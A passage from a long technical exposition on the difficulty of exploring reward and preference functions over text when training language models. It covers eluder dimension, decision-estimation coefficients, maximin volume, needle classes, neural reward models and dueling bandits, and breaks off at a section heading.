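The proof represents each action in the sequence as a point and connects every pair of points with a line. The line is red if the earlier action's function agrees with the truth on the later action, and blue otherwise. Ramsey's theorem guarantees a large group of points whose connecting lines all have the same colour. This group is a star sequence if the lines are red and a threshold sequence if they are blue.

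If the eluder dimension is a million, one of the two numbers must therefore be at least 10. This bound cannot be made much stronger in general, because Li and colleagues show that for every N, some class has eluder dimension N while both numbers are at most of order log N.

The two patterns help explain why a large dimension may be harmless. A threshold sequence isn't a problem for a learner that can start with the strongest push. A star sequence is a serious problem if the exceptions are rare high rewards that no other observation helps locate. If the exceptions are rare low rewards, as in the upside-down neuron, a learner can usually avoid them.

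### Reward models that are neural networks

Developers often train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how a person would score a response. Suppose the learner's reward class contains every function such a network can compute with any weights. If the network uses ReLUs and biases, the class contains biased neurons. With 4,096 inputs and b = 0.9, the construction above gives more than 10^1,476 directions, far more than the 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. The eluder dimension can't exceed the number of actions, but a general bound based on this class would be no better than one that treats the responses as unrelated.

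A different activation function may not help. A "leaky" ReLU returns z for positive inputs and sz for negative ones, where s is a small positive number. For a single neuron, the bound for generalized linear models then applies, with a factor L²/μ² of 10,000 when s = 0.01. But the sum leaky(z) + s · leaky(−z) is zero for negative z and proportional to z for positive z. Dong and colleagues note that two-layer networks can therefore represent an ordinary ReLU, so the exponential lower bound applies again.

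These results are for the worst case over all weights. Training on human scores selects particular weights, which need not produce narrow, isolated peaks. If a random response earns a clearly positive score 1% of the time, a learner finds its first signal after about 100 tries on average. A neuron without a bias is positive on half of the sphere, so the learner needs two tries on average, even though the eluder dimension of such neurons is exponential by the argument for the upside-down neuron.

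The hidden states of real texts may also fill only a small part of the space. If they varied in only 20 directions, the construction would give about 14 million peaks instead of 10^1,476. A useful bound would have to build such facts into the reward class, and we can't infer them from the network's architecture alone.

According to *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), most existing analyses of neural bandits rely on the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which a very wide network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. These analyses restrict the reward class indirectly by assuming that the "effective dimension" in their bounds is small. Dong and colleagues point out that this dimension should be exponential for the biased neuron, because otherwise the bounds would contradict the hardness of the problem. The 2024 paper avoids this assumption by estimating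 the network directly, but it requires the true reward function to be a network with a single layer of neurons.

### Settling for a local maximum

Dong and colleagues respond to these difficulties by changing the goal. They first show how badly optimism can fail when the learner merely considers a hidden peak possible. In their example, the reward is

(1/64) · ⟨θ₁, a⟩ + α · max(0, ⟨θ₂, a⟩ − 31/32),

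with unknown θ₁, θ₂ and α. In truth α is zero, so the reward is linear and its maximum is 1/64. But the learner cannot rule out a peak that adds 1/32 in some direction θ₂. An optimistic learner keeps looking for it, and each failure excludes only a small cap of directions. The search takes at least on the order of 2^d tries. A learner that gave up early would do well here but would miss the peak if it existed, so no method can guarantee a near-best action quickly for every function in this class.

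Their alternative is to look for a local maximum, an action that no small change improves. They count an action as approximately locally maximal if the reward has almost no slope there and curves upwards only slightly, if at all, in any direction. Local regret compares the learner's rewards with the reward of the worst such action.

Their algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model of the reward and plays the action with the highest average predicted reward. The model has to predict the slope and curvature of the true reward as well as its value. The learner estimates the slope and curvature by comparing the rewards of almost identical actions. If the last action was not close to a local maximum, an accurate model leads the learner to an action with a higher true reward. The learner never has to try an action just because its reward is uncertain.

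For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, the local regret after T rounds is of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε is the tolerance for the slope. It depends on the number of inputs only through logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and constants, reaching an average local regret of 0.1 at ε = 0.1 takes about 10^12 rounds.

The value of this guarantee depends on how good the local maxima are. If the rewards are concave, every local maximum is a best action, and Dong and colleagues obtain an ordinary regret bound of order T^(7/8) for certain two-layer networks. For the biased neuron, the guarantee is useless because almost every action lies in the flat region, where the reward is zero and small changes to the action don't affect it. Each such action counts as a local maximum, so a learner can have zero local regret without ever finding the cap.

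ViOlin also requires noiseless rewards, since noise would swamp the tiny differences in reward between neighbouring actions. Dong and colleagues prove that with noisy rewards, some dependence on the number of inputs is unavoidable. In their example, the reward is linear, its weight vector is one of only d candidates, and the noise is Gaussian, yet any method needs on the order of d samples to find even a local maximum. Human scores are noisy, and text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Using ViOlin on a language model would require treating a continuous quantity, such as the model's weights, as the action.

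## One correct text among exponentially many

In a needle class, each function gives 1 to exactly one action and 0 to all others, and every action has its own function. The lock that only opens or stays shut gives a needle class with 10,000 actions. For text, a needle represents a user who wants one exact string and rejects everything else, including the same string with an extra space. There are about 10^470 needles for responses of 100 tokens. Exploration is hopeless if a realistic reward class contains all of them, so it matters which needles we can exclude and on what grounds.

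### Both measures are as large as they can be

As with the lock, all A actions except one can form a sequence in which each action is independent of the earlier ones. This is because the needle at the new action and the needle at the omitted action agree on every earlier action but differ on the new one. The eluder dimension is therefore at least A − 1 at any accuracy below 1.

The eluder dimension is also at most A − 1. Two different needles disagree at exactly two actions, and any set of A − 1 actions includes at least one of them. Two needles that agree on A − 1 actions must therefore be the same, so they cannot differ on the last action. If the class also contains the function that is 0 everywhere, for the case where no response is correct, the dimension rises to A, the maximum for any class on A actions.

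A large eluder dimension does not prove that a class is hard, as the cheating code showed, but for needles the DEC confirms the difficulty. Suppose the learner's reference model gives 0 to every response, as it might after a long run of failures. The adversary places the needle at action i. The learner's regret is 1 − p(i), and it gains information only when it plays i, where the squared Hellinger distance is 2. The adversary's payoff is

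1 − p(i) − 2γp(i).

The adversary chooses the action with the smallest probability, so the learner can do no better than to play all actions equally often. The value of the game is then

1 − (1 + 2γ)/A.

With 10^470 responses, the decision-estimation coefficient is still 0.998 at γ = 10^467. The E2D regret bound includes T times this coefficient, so it gives almost no useful guarantee until the learner has collected a comparable number of scores.

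### How fragile rewards over text are

Some rewards over text resemble needles. A proof checker rejects a proof if a single minus sign should have been a plus. A program that sums the numbers from 1 to n fails its tests if the loop stops at n − 1, although the correct version may differ by only one character. Such rewards violate the assumption that similar texts get similar scores, if "similar" means sharing most characters.

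Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* to language models that receive 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Every wrong sequence receives the same 0, so for a solution of L steps with |S| options each, they put the eluder dimension at order |S|^L. The problem also appears in practice in the training method they study, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If every response fails, all the differences are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

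In their experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters stopped improving after 120 training steps, and raising the number of training questions from 4,000 to 32,000 did not help significantly. After training, the best version still failed all four attempts on 29% of its training questions.

This is only weak evidence for needles. A model that solves a question once in ten attempts fails four times in a row with probability 66%, so some of these questions may need only a few more attempts. Others may be far out of reach, and four attempts are too few to tell which are which. The fragility of proofs, meaning that most neighbours of a correct proof are wrong, is also a weaker property than the one that makes needle classes hard, which is that any string could be the only correct one.

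### Adding functions to a class

If a reward class G contains another class F defined on the same actions, neither the eluder dimension nor the decision-estimation coefficient can be smaller for G than for F. For the eluder dimension, this is because any pair of functions in F that makes an action independent of earlier ones is also in G, so every eluder sequence for F is also one for G.

Adding functions to F without changing the actions cannot lower the DEC. In the game that defines the DEC, the adversary can still choose any function from the original F, whatever distribution the learner plays. Foster and colleagues define the coefficient of a class as the largest value over all reference models in it, and a larger class also contains more reference models. The cheating code does not contradict this, because there the DEC fell when the learner got new actions.

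A class that contains every needle is therefore at least as hard to explore as the needles alone, even if it also contains many easy functions. Restricting the class to functions with short descriptions does not exclude needles. For example, an instruction of at most 120 tokens can quote any 100-token text and tell the grader to give a point for exactly that text and nothing for any other. The class of all graders that can be specified in 120 tokens thus contains a needle for every 100-token text. The logarithm of the class's size is at most about 1,300, so estimating a function in it is easy. Exploring it is still as hard as exploring texts whose rewards are unrelated.

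Approximate linearity does not exclude needles either. Random unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so about 430,000 features are enough to give each of the 10^470 responses a unit vector whose inner product with any other lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the weights equal the correct response's vector, the linear function gives 1 to that response and at most 0.1 to any other, so every needle is linear to within 0.1. If the rewards were exactly linear, 430,000 noiseless scores would be enough to determine all of them.

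*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), which discusses a "needle in a haystack" problem of this type, gives a condition under which approximate linearity does help. If a linear function of d features matches the reward to within ε everywhere, a learner can find an action within ε′ of the best in 3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²)) trials, provided that

ε′ ≥ 2ε · (1 + √(3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²)))).

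For rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative only if ε′ is below 1. With 430,000 features, this requires the features to fit the reward with an error of less than about 0.0002. The permitted error shrinks roughly like 1/√d, where d is the number of features, so a larger set of features has to fit the reward more closely.

### Many correct texts

Real rewards usually accept more than one text, so the premise that a class admits all needles can be questioned. But the number of correct texts does not reliably indicate how hard the problem is. If a user accepts any response that begins with one particular 10-token phrase, about 10^423 responses of 100 tokens are correct, yet a uniformly sampled string is correct with probability only 10^−47.

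The learner may of course sample from a better distribution than the uniform one. It has to choose this distribution before it knows the reward function, so the distribution should work for every function in the class. The generalized maximin volume measures how well this can succeed. At tolerance α, it is

v_α(F) = max over p, min over f in F, of P( f(a_f) − f(a) ≤ α ),

where the learner draws a from p, and a_f is the best action under f. (Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum.)

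For example, suppose there are four responses and three possible graders. The first accepts responses 1 and 2, the second accepts 2 and 3, and the third accepts 3 and 4. A learner that plays responses 2 and 3 with probability 1/2 each satisfies each grader at least half the time. No distribution guarantees more, because the first and third graders accept no response in common. The volume is therefore 1/2. For A needles the volume is 1/A, and for infinitely many it is zero.

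By Hanneke and Wang's theorem, a class is learnable under arbitrary noise if and only if this volume is positive at every tolerance. Both directions of the proof are short.

If the volume v at tolerance α/2 is positive, the learner can find a near-optimal action by sampling. It draws (1/v) · log(2/δ) actions from the best distribution p. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, one of them has a mean reward within α/2 of the best action's mean reward. The learner then plays each sampled action often enough to estimate its mean reward to within α/4 and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which is within α of the best.

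For the other half, suppose a learner finds a near-best action in T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. When rewards are 0 or 1, we can answer its queries with fair coin flips instead. For any true function, the flips have probability 2^−T of matching the rewards it would have produced, and in that case the learner still succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Its final choice is therefore near-best with probability at least (1 − δ) · 2^−T for every function in the class. Since the coin flips do not depend on the true function, the final choice has one fixed distribution, so the volume is at least (1 − δ) · 2^−T.

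These two halves are why the lower bound of log(1/v) scores and the upper bound of 1/v scores are so far apart. For needles over 100-token responses, the lower bound is about 1,560 and the upper bound is 10^470. The true number is close to the upper bound.

For linear rewards it is near the lower one. With 4,096 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the near-best directions form a cap that covers less than 10^−1,476 of the sphere, so finding one by sampling alone would be hopeless. A learner that uses linearity would need an estimated 1.7 billion scores. A ReLU neuron with a bias of 0.9 has a positive reward on exactly the same cap, but no method can find that cap quickly because the reward is zero everywhere else, whereas linear rewards outside the cap help the learner locate it.

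Hanneke and Wang also construct the cases in between by putting a group of N candidates at the end of each path in their tree of revealing actions. With a million candidates in groups of 1,000, a learner follows about 10 hints to the right group and then tests its 1,000 members. The number of actions to try ranges from about 20 to a million depending on the group size, but the volume is always one in a million.

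The theorem requires the noise. The class in which Brukhim and colleagues combine K ordinary actions with one revealing action has volume v = 1/K. If K is a million, one query is enough once the noise variance falls below order 1/10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, so even the lower bound of log(1/v) fails.

### Coverage and the DEC

The inverse of the volume is the fractional covering number. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a general method for lower bounds, independently of Hanneke and Wang's argument. An ordinary cover is a list of actions that contains a near-best one for every function in the class. The fractional version replaces the list with a probability distribution over actions.

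Under mild conditions, the volume also has a second form, in which an adversary chooses a distribution over reward functions so that no single action is near-best with high probability, rather than the learner choosing a distribution over actions. For needles, the uniform distribution gives every response a 1/A chance of being correct. Both forms have the same value, so a small volume means that under some prior over reward functions, any first guess is almost certainly wrong.

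Chen and colleagues combine this number, N, with the constrained DEC. Let T_DEC be the smallest value of 1/ε² at which the constrained DEC falls to the target average regret Δ. Earlier bounds put the necessary number of rounds between T_DEC and T_DEC · log|F|. In the new bounds, log N appears on both sides:

max{ T_DEC(F), log N } ≤ rounds needed ≤ T_DEC(co F) · log N,

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and small differences in the tolerance. Here co F is the convex hull of F, the class of all weighted averages of its functions. The result also requires that the DEC does not shrink too quickly with ε.

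If F contains all such averages, the larger side is at most the square of the smaller, because the product of two numbers is at most the square of the larger number. For linear rewards, T_DEC is of order d/Δ² and log N is of order d, so their product is the correct d²/Δ². The fractional covering number supplies the estimation term missing from the DEC. With 4,096 features and Δ = 0.1, the product is 1.7 billion, whereas the DEC alone gave 410,000.

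It can also be much smaller than the usual estimation term. For concave rewards in d dimensions, the logarithm of the covering number grows exponentially with d, but log N grows only about linearly. The learner only needs to estimate which action is good, so it can leave much of the reward function undetermined.

For needles, T_DEC is large, while the logarithm of N is only 1,082 for responses of 100 tokens. As long as ε² is at least 2/A, some response is so rare in the learner's distribution that the adversary can hide the needle there, so T_DEC is at least about A/2.

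The standard DEC can also fail to distinguish learnable classes from unlearnable ones when the noise is arbitrary. Hanneke and Wang compare the class of all functions on two actions, which is learnable, with the class of needles of height 1/2 on the real line, which is not. Under arbitrary noise, a learner can't estimate whole reward distributions, so the DEC's limit on Hellinger distance excludes no function, and the coefficient is 1/2 for both classes. Their variant compares only average rewards and replaces the expected regret with the probability of missing the best reward by more than α. A class is learnable if and only if, for every α, enough rounds of estimation bring this probability below 1.

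### A pretrained model as the sampling distribution

A pretrained language model is a distribution over texts, and a far better one than the uniform distribution. Suppose that, for every reward function in the class, the model produces a near-best response with probability at least 1/1,000. Then the volume is at least 1/1,000, however many texts there are. The probability that 3,000 independent samples all miss is

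(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 5%.

If a checker can verify an answer without error, this takes 3,000 scores. With noisy scores, a tolerance of 0.1 and a total failure probability of 10%, Hanneke and Wang's procedure also draws about 3,000 responses but scores each of them about 9,400 times, for 28 million scores in total. They aimed to prove learnability, and a practical method would drop poor responses early.

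Chen and colleagues obtain a regret bound in the same way. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most ΔT + √(NT), where the second term is the ordinary bandit bound with N in place of the number of actions. With N = 1,000, that term falls to 0.1 per round after about 100,000 rounds, whereas the bound for unrelated texts would require 10^472 rounds.

The assumption achieves this by excluding almost all needles. The probabilities of different texts add up to at most 1, so a model can give a probability of 1/1,000 or more to at most 1,000 texts. At most 1,000 of the 10^470 needles therefore satisfy the condition. More generally, the class can contain at most 1,000 reward functions whose near-best responses do not overlap. With a different pretrained model, different needles may satisfy the condition, but still at most 1,000.

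The low difficulty therefore comes from a prior about which responses people are likely to want, not from rewards over language being simpler. This prior may be wrong in the cases where a developer hopes for something new. For example, a correct proof that uses an unfamiliar idea may have negligible probability under a model trained on existing proofs.

The condition is harder to meet for longer texts. For one particular text of 100 tokens to have a probability of 1/1,000, the model must give each token a probability of about 93% on average (as a geometric mean). For 1,000 tokens, the average must be about 99.3%. A longer answer can meet the condition only if the model gives most tokens a probability close to 1 or if many different wordings are correct. Many wordings are often correct for essays and proofs in ordinary language, but less often for a long calculation in which every digit matters.

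Developers can test the assumption on a given question. If 3,000 graded samples contain no correct answer, a success probability of 1/1,000 becomes implausible. Zhang and colleagues' experiments had four failed attempts per question, which is far too few, since a model with that success probability would fail all four 99.6% of the time. But the volume is a minimum over the whole class, and tests on questions with known answers do not establish it for untried rewards.

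### Rewards that change during training

So far the reward function has stayed fixed. In debate training it can change, because an argument that wins today may lose next week if the opponent finds a reply. If developers also retrain the judge, the standard for winning changes too. The learner then faces a different reward function f_t in each round.

In *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (May 2026), Hanneke and Wang let an adversary choose f_t from the class in every round. Regret now compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. They prove that average regret can go to zero if and only if the volume of the convex hull is positive at every tolerance.

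The convex hull matters because the total reward of a fixed action over T rounds is T times its reward under the average of f₁, …, f_T. This average belongs to the hull but may lie outside the original class, and it can be much harder to explore than any of the functions being averaged.

The paper's example uses the numbers between 0 and 1 as actions, and the class contains all functions that give 1 to exactly half of them and 0 to the rest. For any fixed function, a random action is best with probability 1/2, so the volume is 1/2. Two functions can both reward one particular action but otherwise reward opposite halves. Their average is 1 at the shared action and 1/2 everywhere else. The shared action can be any action, so the volume of the hull is zero for any tolerance below 1/2.

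The same can happen with text. Suppose one judge accepts only formal answers and another only informal ones, except for one text that both accept. With either judge alone, the learner soon finds an acceptable answer. If the two alternate unpredictably, almost every response is accepted half the time, and the learner has to find the one that is always accepted among 10^470 possible responses.

When the hull has positive volume v, the learner can again begin by sampling actions. If the adversary fixes the sequence of functions in advance, (2/v) · log T samples are enough, and the learner can then run a standard adversarial bandit algorithm on the sampled actions. At v = 1/1,000, the resulting bound is useless after a million rounds, but after a billion it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.06 plus the tolerance.

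An adversary that reacts to the learner could make every action on the shortlist fail. Hanneke and Wang therefore replace the shortlist with a finite list of distributions over actions. For every function in the hull, at least one of these distributions produces a near-best action with high probability. The learner chooses among the distributions and draws a fresh action each time. Hanneke and Wang show that such a list exists whenever the hull has a positive volume, so exactly the same classes are learnable whether or not the adversary reacts to the learner.

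The existence proof is of little practical help because its bound on the length of the list can be enormous. If the relevant volume is 1/1,000 and each distribution may miss 10% of the time, this bound is about e^608,000, and the regret bound grows with the square root of the list's length. Whether much shorter lists always exist is an open problem.

For debate, a pretrained model's samples must therefore include arguments that do well on average against all the judges and opponents that appear during training, not just the current ones. Low regret would then be valuable, because in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium if both players' average regret goes to zero.

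The adversarial setting may be too pessimistic for judges. If developers retrain a judge ten times and keep it fixed in between, the learner faces ten ordinary problems, and the volume of the original class is enough for each. An opponent that updates as often as the learner doesn't stay fixed in this way, and it is trained to make the learner lose.

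## Pairwise preferences between texts

A debate judge picks the better of two arguments rather than scoring each one. Developers collect much of the human feedback for ordinary training in the same way, by asking a person which of two responses to a prompt is better. The answer gives the learner at most one bit of information, and how much it gives depends on both responses.

### The Bradley–Terry model

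The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response a has a reward r(a), and that the judge prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u).

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the judge prefers the first with probability σ(1) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change this probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

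We can apply the eluder dimension by treating the pair of responses as the action and the preference probability as its reward. If r is linear in d features, this probability is σ(⟨θ, φ(a) − φ(b)⟩), which is a generalized linear model with the logistic function as its link.

### The slope of the link

The earlier eluder bound for generalized linear models exceeds the linear one by a factor of L²/μ², where L is the link's steepest slope and μ its flattest. The factor arises because the link weakens the inequality φᵀV⁻¹φ > 1/2 from the linear proof. If two candidates differ by ε in their predicted probabilities on the old pairs, their weighted sums may differ by as much as ε/μ. On a new pair, a difference of just over ε/L in the weighted sums may be enough to make the probabilities differ by more than ε. The inequality becomes

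φᵀV⁻¹φ > μ²/(2L²),

where φ is now the difference between the two responses' features. Each independent pair may therefore add much less to the determinant of V, which leaves room for a longer sequence.

The slope of the logistic function, σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), peaks at 1/4 when u = 0 and falls roughly like e^−|u| for large reward differences u. The table shows how the ratio depends on the largest reward difference between any two responses.

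| Largest difference | Preference probability | Slope there | L/μ | L²/μ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 14 | 200 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.00247 | 101 | 10,300 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000454 | 5,500 | 30 million |

Suppose a learner always compares its response with the same reference text and measures regret in the probability of winning. For linear rewards with 4,096 features, the earlier estimate was 1.7 billion scores to reach an average regret of 0.1. If rewards can differ by as much as 6, multiplying by the factor in the last column gives about 2 × 10^13 comparisons.

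This happens because comparisons saturate. When one response is clearly better, a comparison gives almost no information about how much better it is. A response that is better than the reference by 6 loses about once in 400 comparisons, and one that is better by 8 loses about once in 3,000. Based on the squared Hellinger distance, telling these two cases apart takes about a thousand comparisons, while telling a difference of 0 from a difference of 2 takes about five. A learner that wants to know which of the two good responses is better should therefore compare them with each other, since the judge will prefer the better one 88% of the time.

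### The localized eluder dimension

The factor L²/μ² comes from an upper bound that could be loose, but Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the dimension itself can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. In their bandits, each action has a cost between 0 and 1, and in the main example the average cost is a logistic function of a linear score. For comparisons with a fixed reference, the cost would be the probability of losing. They measure how far a candidate function is from the truth by how much its expected log loss exceeds that of the true function.

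In their construction, every action has a true score of −S/2, where S bounds the length of the weight vector, so all costs are close to zero. For each action, one candidate raises that action's score to 0, and so its cost to 1/2, while leaving all other scores near −S/2. The logistic curve is so flat near −S/2 that small changes in the score hardly affect the cost. The candidate therefore nearly matches the truth on the earlier actions, much as a needle does. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such actions.

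However, the lower bound grows slowly at first. With 4,096 features, it is about 174 at S = 6 and does not exceed the number of features until S is close to 300. At that point the true costs in the construction are around e^−150, and no human judge is that consistent. The theorem shows that a general analysis cannot avoid the exponential factor, but it does not show that the dimension is huge for the ranges in the table.

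The localized dimension addresses this problem by counting fewer sequences. A sequence is independent at scale ω if, for each action in it, some candidate's expected excess losses on the earlier actions sum to at most ω, but its expected excess loss on this action is more than ω. The global dimension is the length of the longest such sequence over all scales ω ≥ ε, while the localized dimension considers only scales between ε and a cap.

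A small cap helps because the loss is convex in the weights. Moving a candidate's weights towards the true ones never raises its expected excess loss on any action, and we can stop when the loss on the new action equals ω. With a cap of 1/(12e^S), the candidate's scores then differ from the true scores by at most 1 on all the actions involved. Over that distance, the slope of the logistic curve changes by at most a factor of e, so a constant replaces L/μ. The localized dimension is of order d log(1 + S²/ε), almost as small as for linear rewards.

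The algorithm is ordinary optimism, except that it uses log loss to build the confidence set. Squared loss cannot give this kind of bound. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T rounds is of order

d√(S · η\* · T) + d²S²e^S,

where η\* is the average cost of the best action. The exponential factor is now in a term that hardly grows with T. If the best response loses only 1% of its comparisons, the first term is a tenth of what it would be at η\* = 1. With e^S in the first term this gain could disappear, because η\* itself can be as small as about e^−S. For logistic bandits, the first term nearly matches a known lower bound of order d√(η\*(1 − η\*)T). An earlier algorithm achieved a similar result with a warm-up phase that narrowed down the weights, whereas here the localization happens only in the proof.

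### Choosing what to compare

With a fixed reference, the learner cannot avoid saturated comparisons once its responses are much better than the reference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, let the learner choose both responses, which makes the problem a dueling bandit. The regret in a round that compares a with b is the total shortfall of the two responses, 2r(a\*) − r(a) − r(b). The main assumptions are that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the true reward function belongs to a known class with values between −B and B.

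Their algorithm, SI-CDB, treats the two responses differently. It fits a reward function r₁ to all past comparisons by maximum likelihood and plays the response a that is best under r₁. Then it forms a confidence set of reward functions that fit almost as well as r₁. From these it picks a function r₂, together with an opponent b, to maximize

r₁(b) + 2[ (r₁(a) − r₁(b)) − (r₂(a) − r₂(b)) ].

The first term favours opponents with high estimated rewards, and the bracket favours opponents whose reward relative to a may be higher than under r₁. For example, suppose a has an estimated reward of 3. One opponent has an estimate of 2.5, but a function in the confidence set puts it 0.5 ahead of a, so its value is 2.5 + 2(0.5 + 0.5) = 4.5. Another has an estimate of −3, which is 6 below a, but the gap could be as small as 4, so its value is −3 + 2(6 − 4) = 1. The learner picks the first opponent, even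 though it is more uncertain about the second, and the resulting comparison is far from saturated.

The choice of b also controls regret. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of r₁ and r₂ in the reward difference between the two responses actually compared. If the true reward function is in the confidence set, then the best response, paired with that function, was one of the options when the learner chose b. Its value is therefore no higher than that of the pair the learner chose. Since a is the best response under r₁, the estimate for the best response cannot exceed that for a, and rearranging gives

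regret of the round ≤ e₁ + 2e₂.

In a round where both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u. Both responses are then nearly optimal, so their true rewards differ by at most 3u and their estimated rewards by at most 4u. The link is steep at such small differences, so the comparison is informative. This argument works only if both responses count towards regret. If only a counted, the learner could compare an excellent response with a terrible one without incurring regret and learn almost nothing. Rounds with larger errors can be saturated, but a counting argument with the localized dimension shows that their number grows only logarithmically with T.

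For linear rewards, the resulting bound is, up to logarithms,

Regret ≤ order of d√(BT) + d²B²/σ′(2B)².

Zhang and colleagues call the algorithm saturation-insensitive because the exponential factor 1/σ′(2B) no longer multiplies √T. The factor remains in the second term, however, which can dominate for text. With 4,096 features and B = 3, the first term alone would give an average regret of 0.1 after about 5 billion comparisons, ignoring constants. The second term raises the number of comparisons to about 2.5 × 10^14. An older type of bound, with 1/σ′(6) ≈ 405 multiplying d√T, gives about 2.8 × 10^14, so the improvement is negligible at this accuracy. For an average regret of 0.01, the new bound requires about a tenth as many comparisons as the older one.

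The theorem also covers nonlinear reward classes, but its bound is small only if the class has a small localized dimension. Zhang and colleagues compute that dimension only for the linear class. Each round requires an exact search over all responses and all functions in the confidence set, which they acknowledge is demanding.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. Human preferences can violate this by forming a cycle, which no single score per text can represent. For example, someone might prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a witty one, and the witty one to the short one.

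Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a model that can. Each response still has d known features, but the preference probability is

P(a ≻ b) = σ( φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b) ),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This condition ensures that the probabilities of preferring a to b and b to a add up to 1. In the example, let each answer have one feature of its own. The matrix with rows (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) then makes the judge choose the short answer over the thorough one, the thorough one over the witty one and the witty one over the short one, each time with probability 73%.

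No answer is best in this case, so the learner looks for an equilibrium strategy, one that no opponent beats more than half the time. Here, this strategy would give each answer with probability 1/3.

The price of this generality is a larger eluder dimension. Lee and colleagues bound it by order d² · (L²/μ²) · log(1/ε), so the squared slope ratio appears again and d² replaces d. For a linear link they also prove a lower bound of

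½d(d − 1) · log₄( S / (√3 · ε) ),

where S now limits the size of Θ. With 4,096 features, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 8.4 million.

This lower bound provably holds even for matrices of low rank, although a matrix of rank 2r has only on the order of dr unknowns, or about 4,096 for r = 1. The eluder dimension stays large because a matrix of rank 2 can contain an interaction between just two features and no others. There are ½d(d − 1) such pairs, and testing one pair reveals nothing about the next.

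Lee and colleagues therefore do not use the eluder dimension for their own regret bounds. They assume that the learner can sample responses whose features cover all d directions, so it does not have to search for informative responses. One of their algorithms explores in this way for a while, fits a low-rank matrix and then commits to the resulting equilibrium. Its regret bound has no explicit power of d, but it depends on the quality of the coverage, and good coverage is harder to achieve as d grows. Even with the best possible coverage, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵ rounds, which is about 10^18 for 4,096 features.

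### Low rank with known response features

Low rank had been more useful in an earlier setting, which Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024) studied in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*. The learner responds to an instruction, and the teacher then names an instruction that the response would have suited, rather than scoring or comparing responses. For example, if a robot told to go to the couch stops at the television, the teacher says "go to the television". The hidden reward is the probability that the teacher would have named the original instruction.

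Even this richer feedback does not help in general. Misra and colleagues prove that with K possible responses, every learner has regret of order √(KT) in some case. Their example has two instructions, A and B. For every response except one, the teacher names A and B equally often. For the remaining response, it names A slightly more often. Nothing about the other responses helps the learner find this one, so with 10^470 texts the learner has no practical chance of finding it.

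The dependence on K disappears if the teacher's probabilities have low rank:

P(instruction x | response y) = f(x)ᵀ g(y), with f(x) and g(y) of length d.

For instance, a teacher might first recognize a response as a translation, a summary or a joke, and then phrase an instruction for that kind of task. The phrasing depends on the response only through the probabilities of these three kinds, so d = 3 regardless of the number of texts. If the learner knows g and has a finite class of N candidates for f, an optimistic algorithm achieves regret of order √(dT log N), up to logarithmic factors.

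Assuming that the learner knows g makes the problem much simpler, because only d numbers per instruction remain to be learned. In the bilinear preference model, the features are also known, but the unknown matrix can still link any two of them. Misra and colleagues say that an unknown g makes the problem substantially harder, and suggest the eluder dimension of the combined model as one way to analyse it.

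### Several imperfect judges

So far, every judge has followed the assumed model exactly. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* keeps an ideal score but lets the actual judges deviate from it. In each of T rounds, M judges compare the learner's output with that of a fixed reference policy. Each judge's preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones, as long as the differences add up to at most ω over all rounds. Leaving out the dimension and logarithms, the best possible regret is of order

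√(T/M) + ω.

With a million rounds and four judges, the first term is 500. Adding judges helps only while ω is below about 500, an average deviation of 0.0005 per comparison. A learner that pools all the answers and ignores the deviations can have much higher regret, of order ω√T, which is 500,000 at ω = 500. The proposed algorithm avoids the extra factor by giving less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about when it made them.

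The term ω is unavoidable. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one of two responses by a margin of ω/T, but the actual judges flip fair coins. Their total deviation is at most ω. The learner gets no information and picks the worse response half the time, so it loses about ω/2. Therefore, if all judges share a persistent bias that can shift their probabilities by one percentage point in every comparison, no number of comparisons or judges can guarantee an average regret much below 0.01.

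The upper bound for general classes also contains the eluder dimension. For text, the effect of adding a token is known, so the relevant form is

Regret ≤ order of √(dim · log N · T/M) + ω · dim.

The dimension also multiplies the deviations, so with a dimension of 4,096, the guarantee is useless once the average deviation exceeds 1/4,096, or about 0.02 percentage points. The lower bound does not rule out much better performance. The dimension used here is also the global one for the class of preference probabilities, which saturation can make far larger than the number of features.

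### Which results have been tested on text

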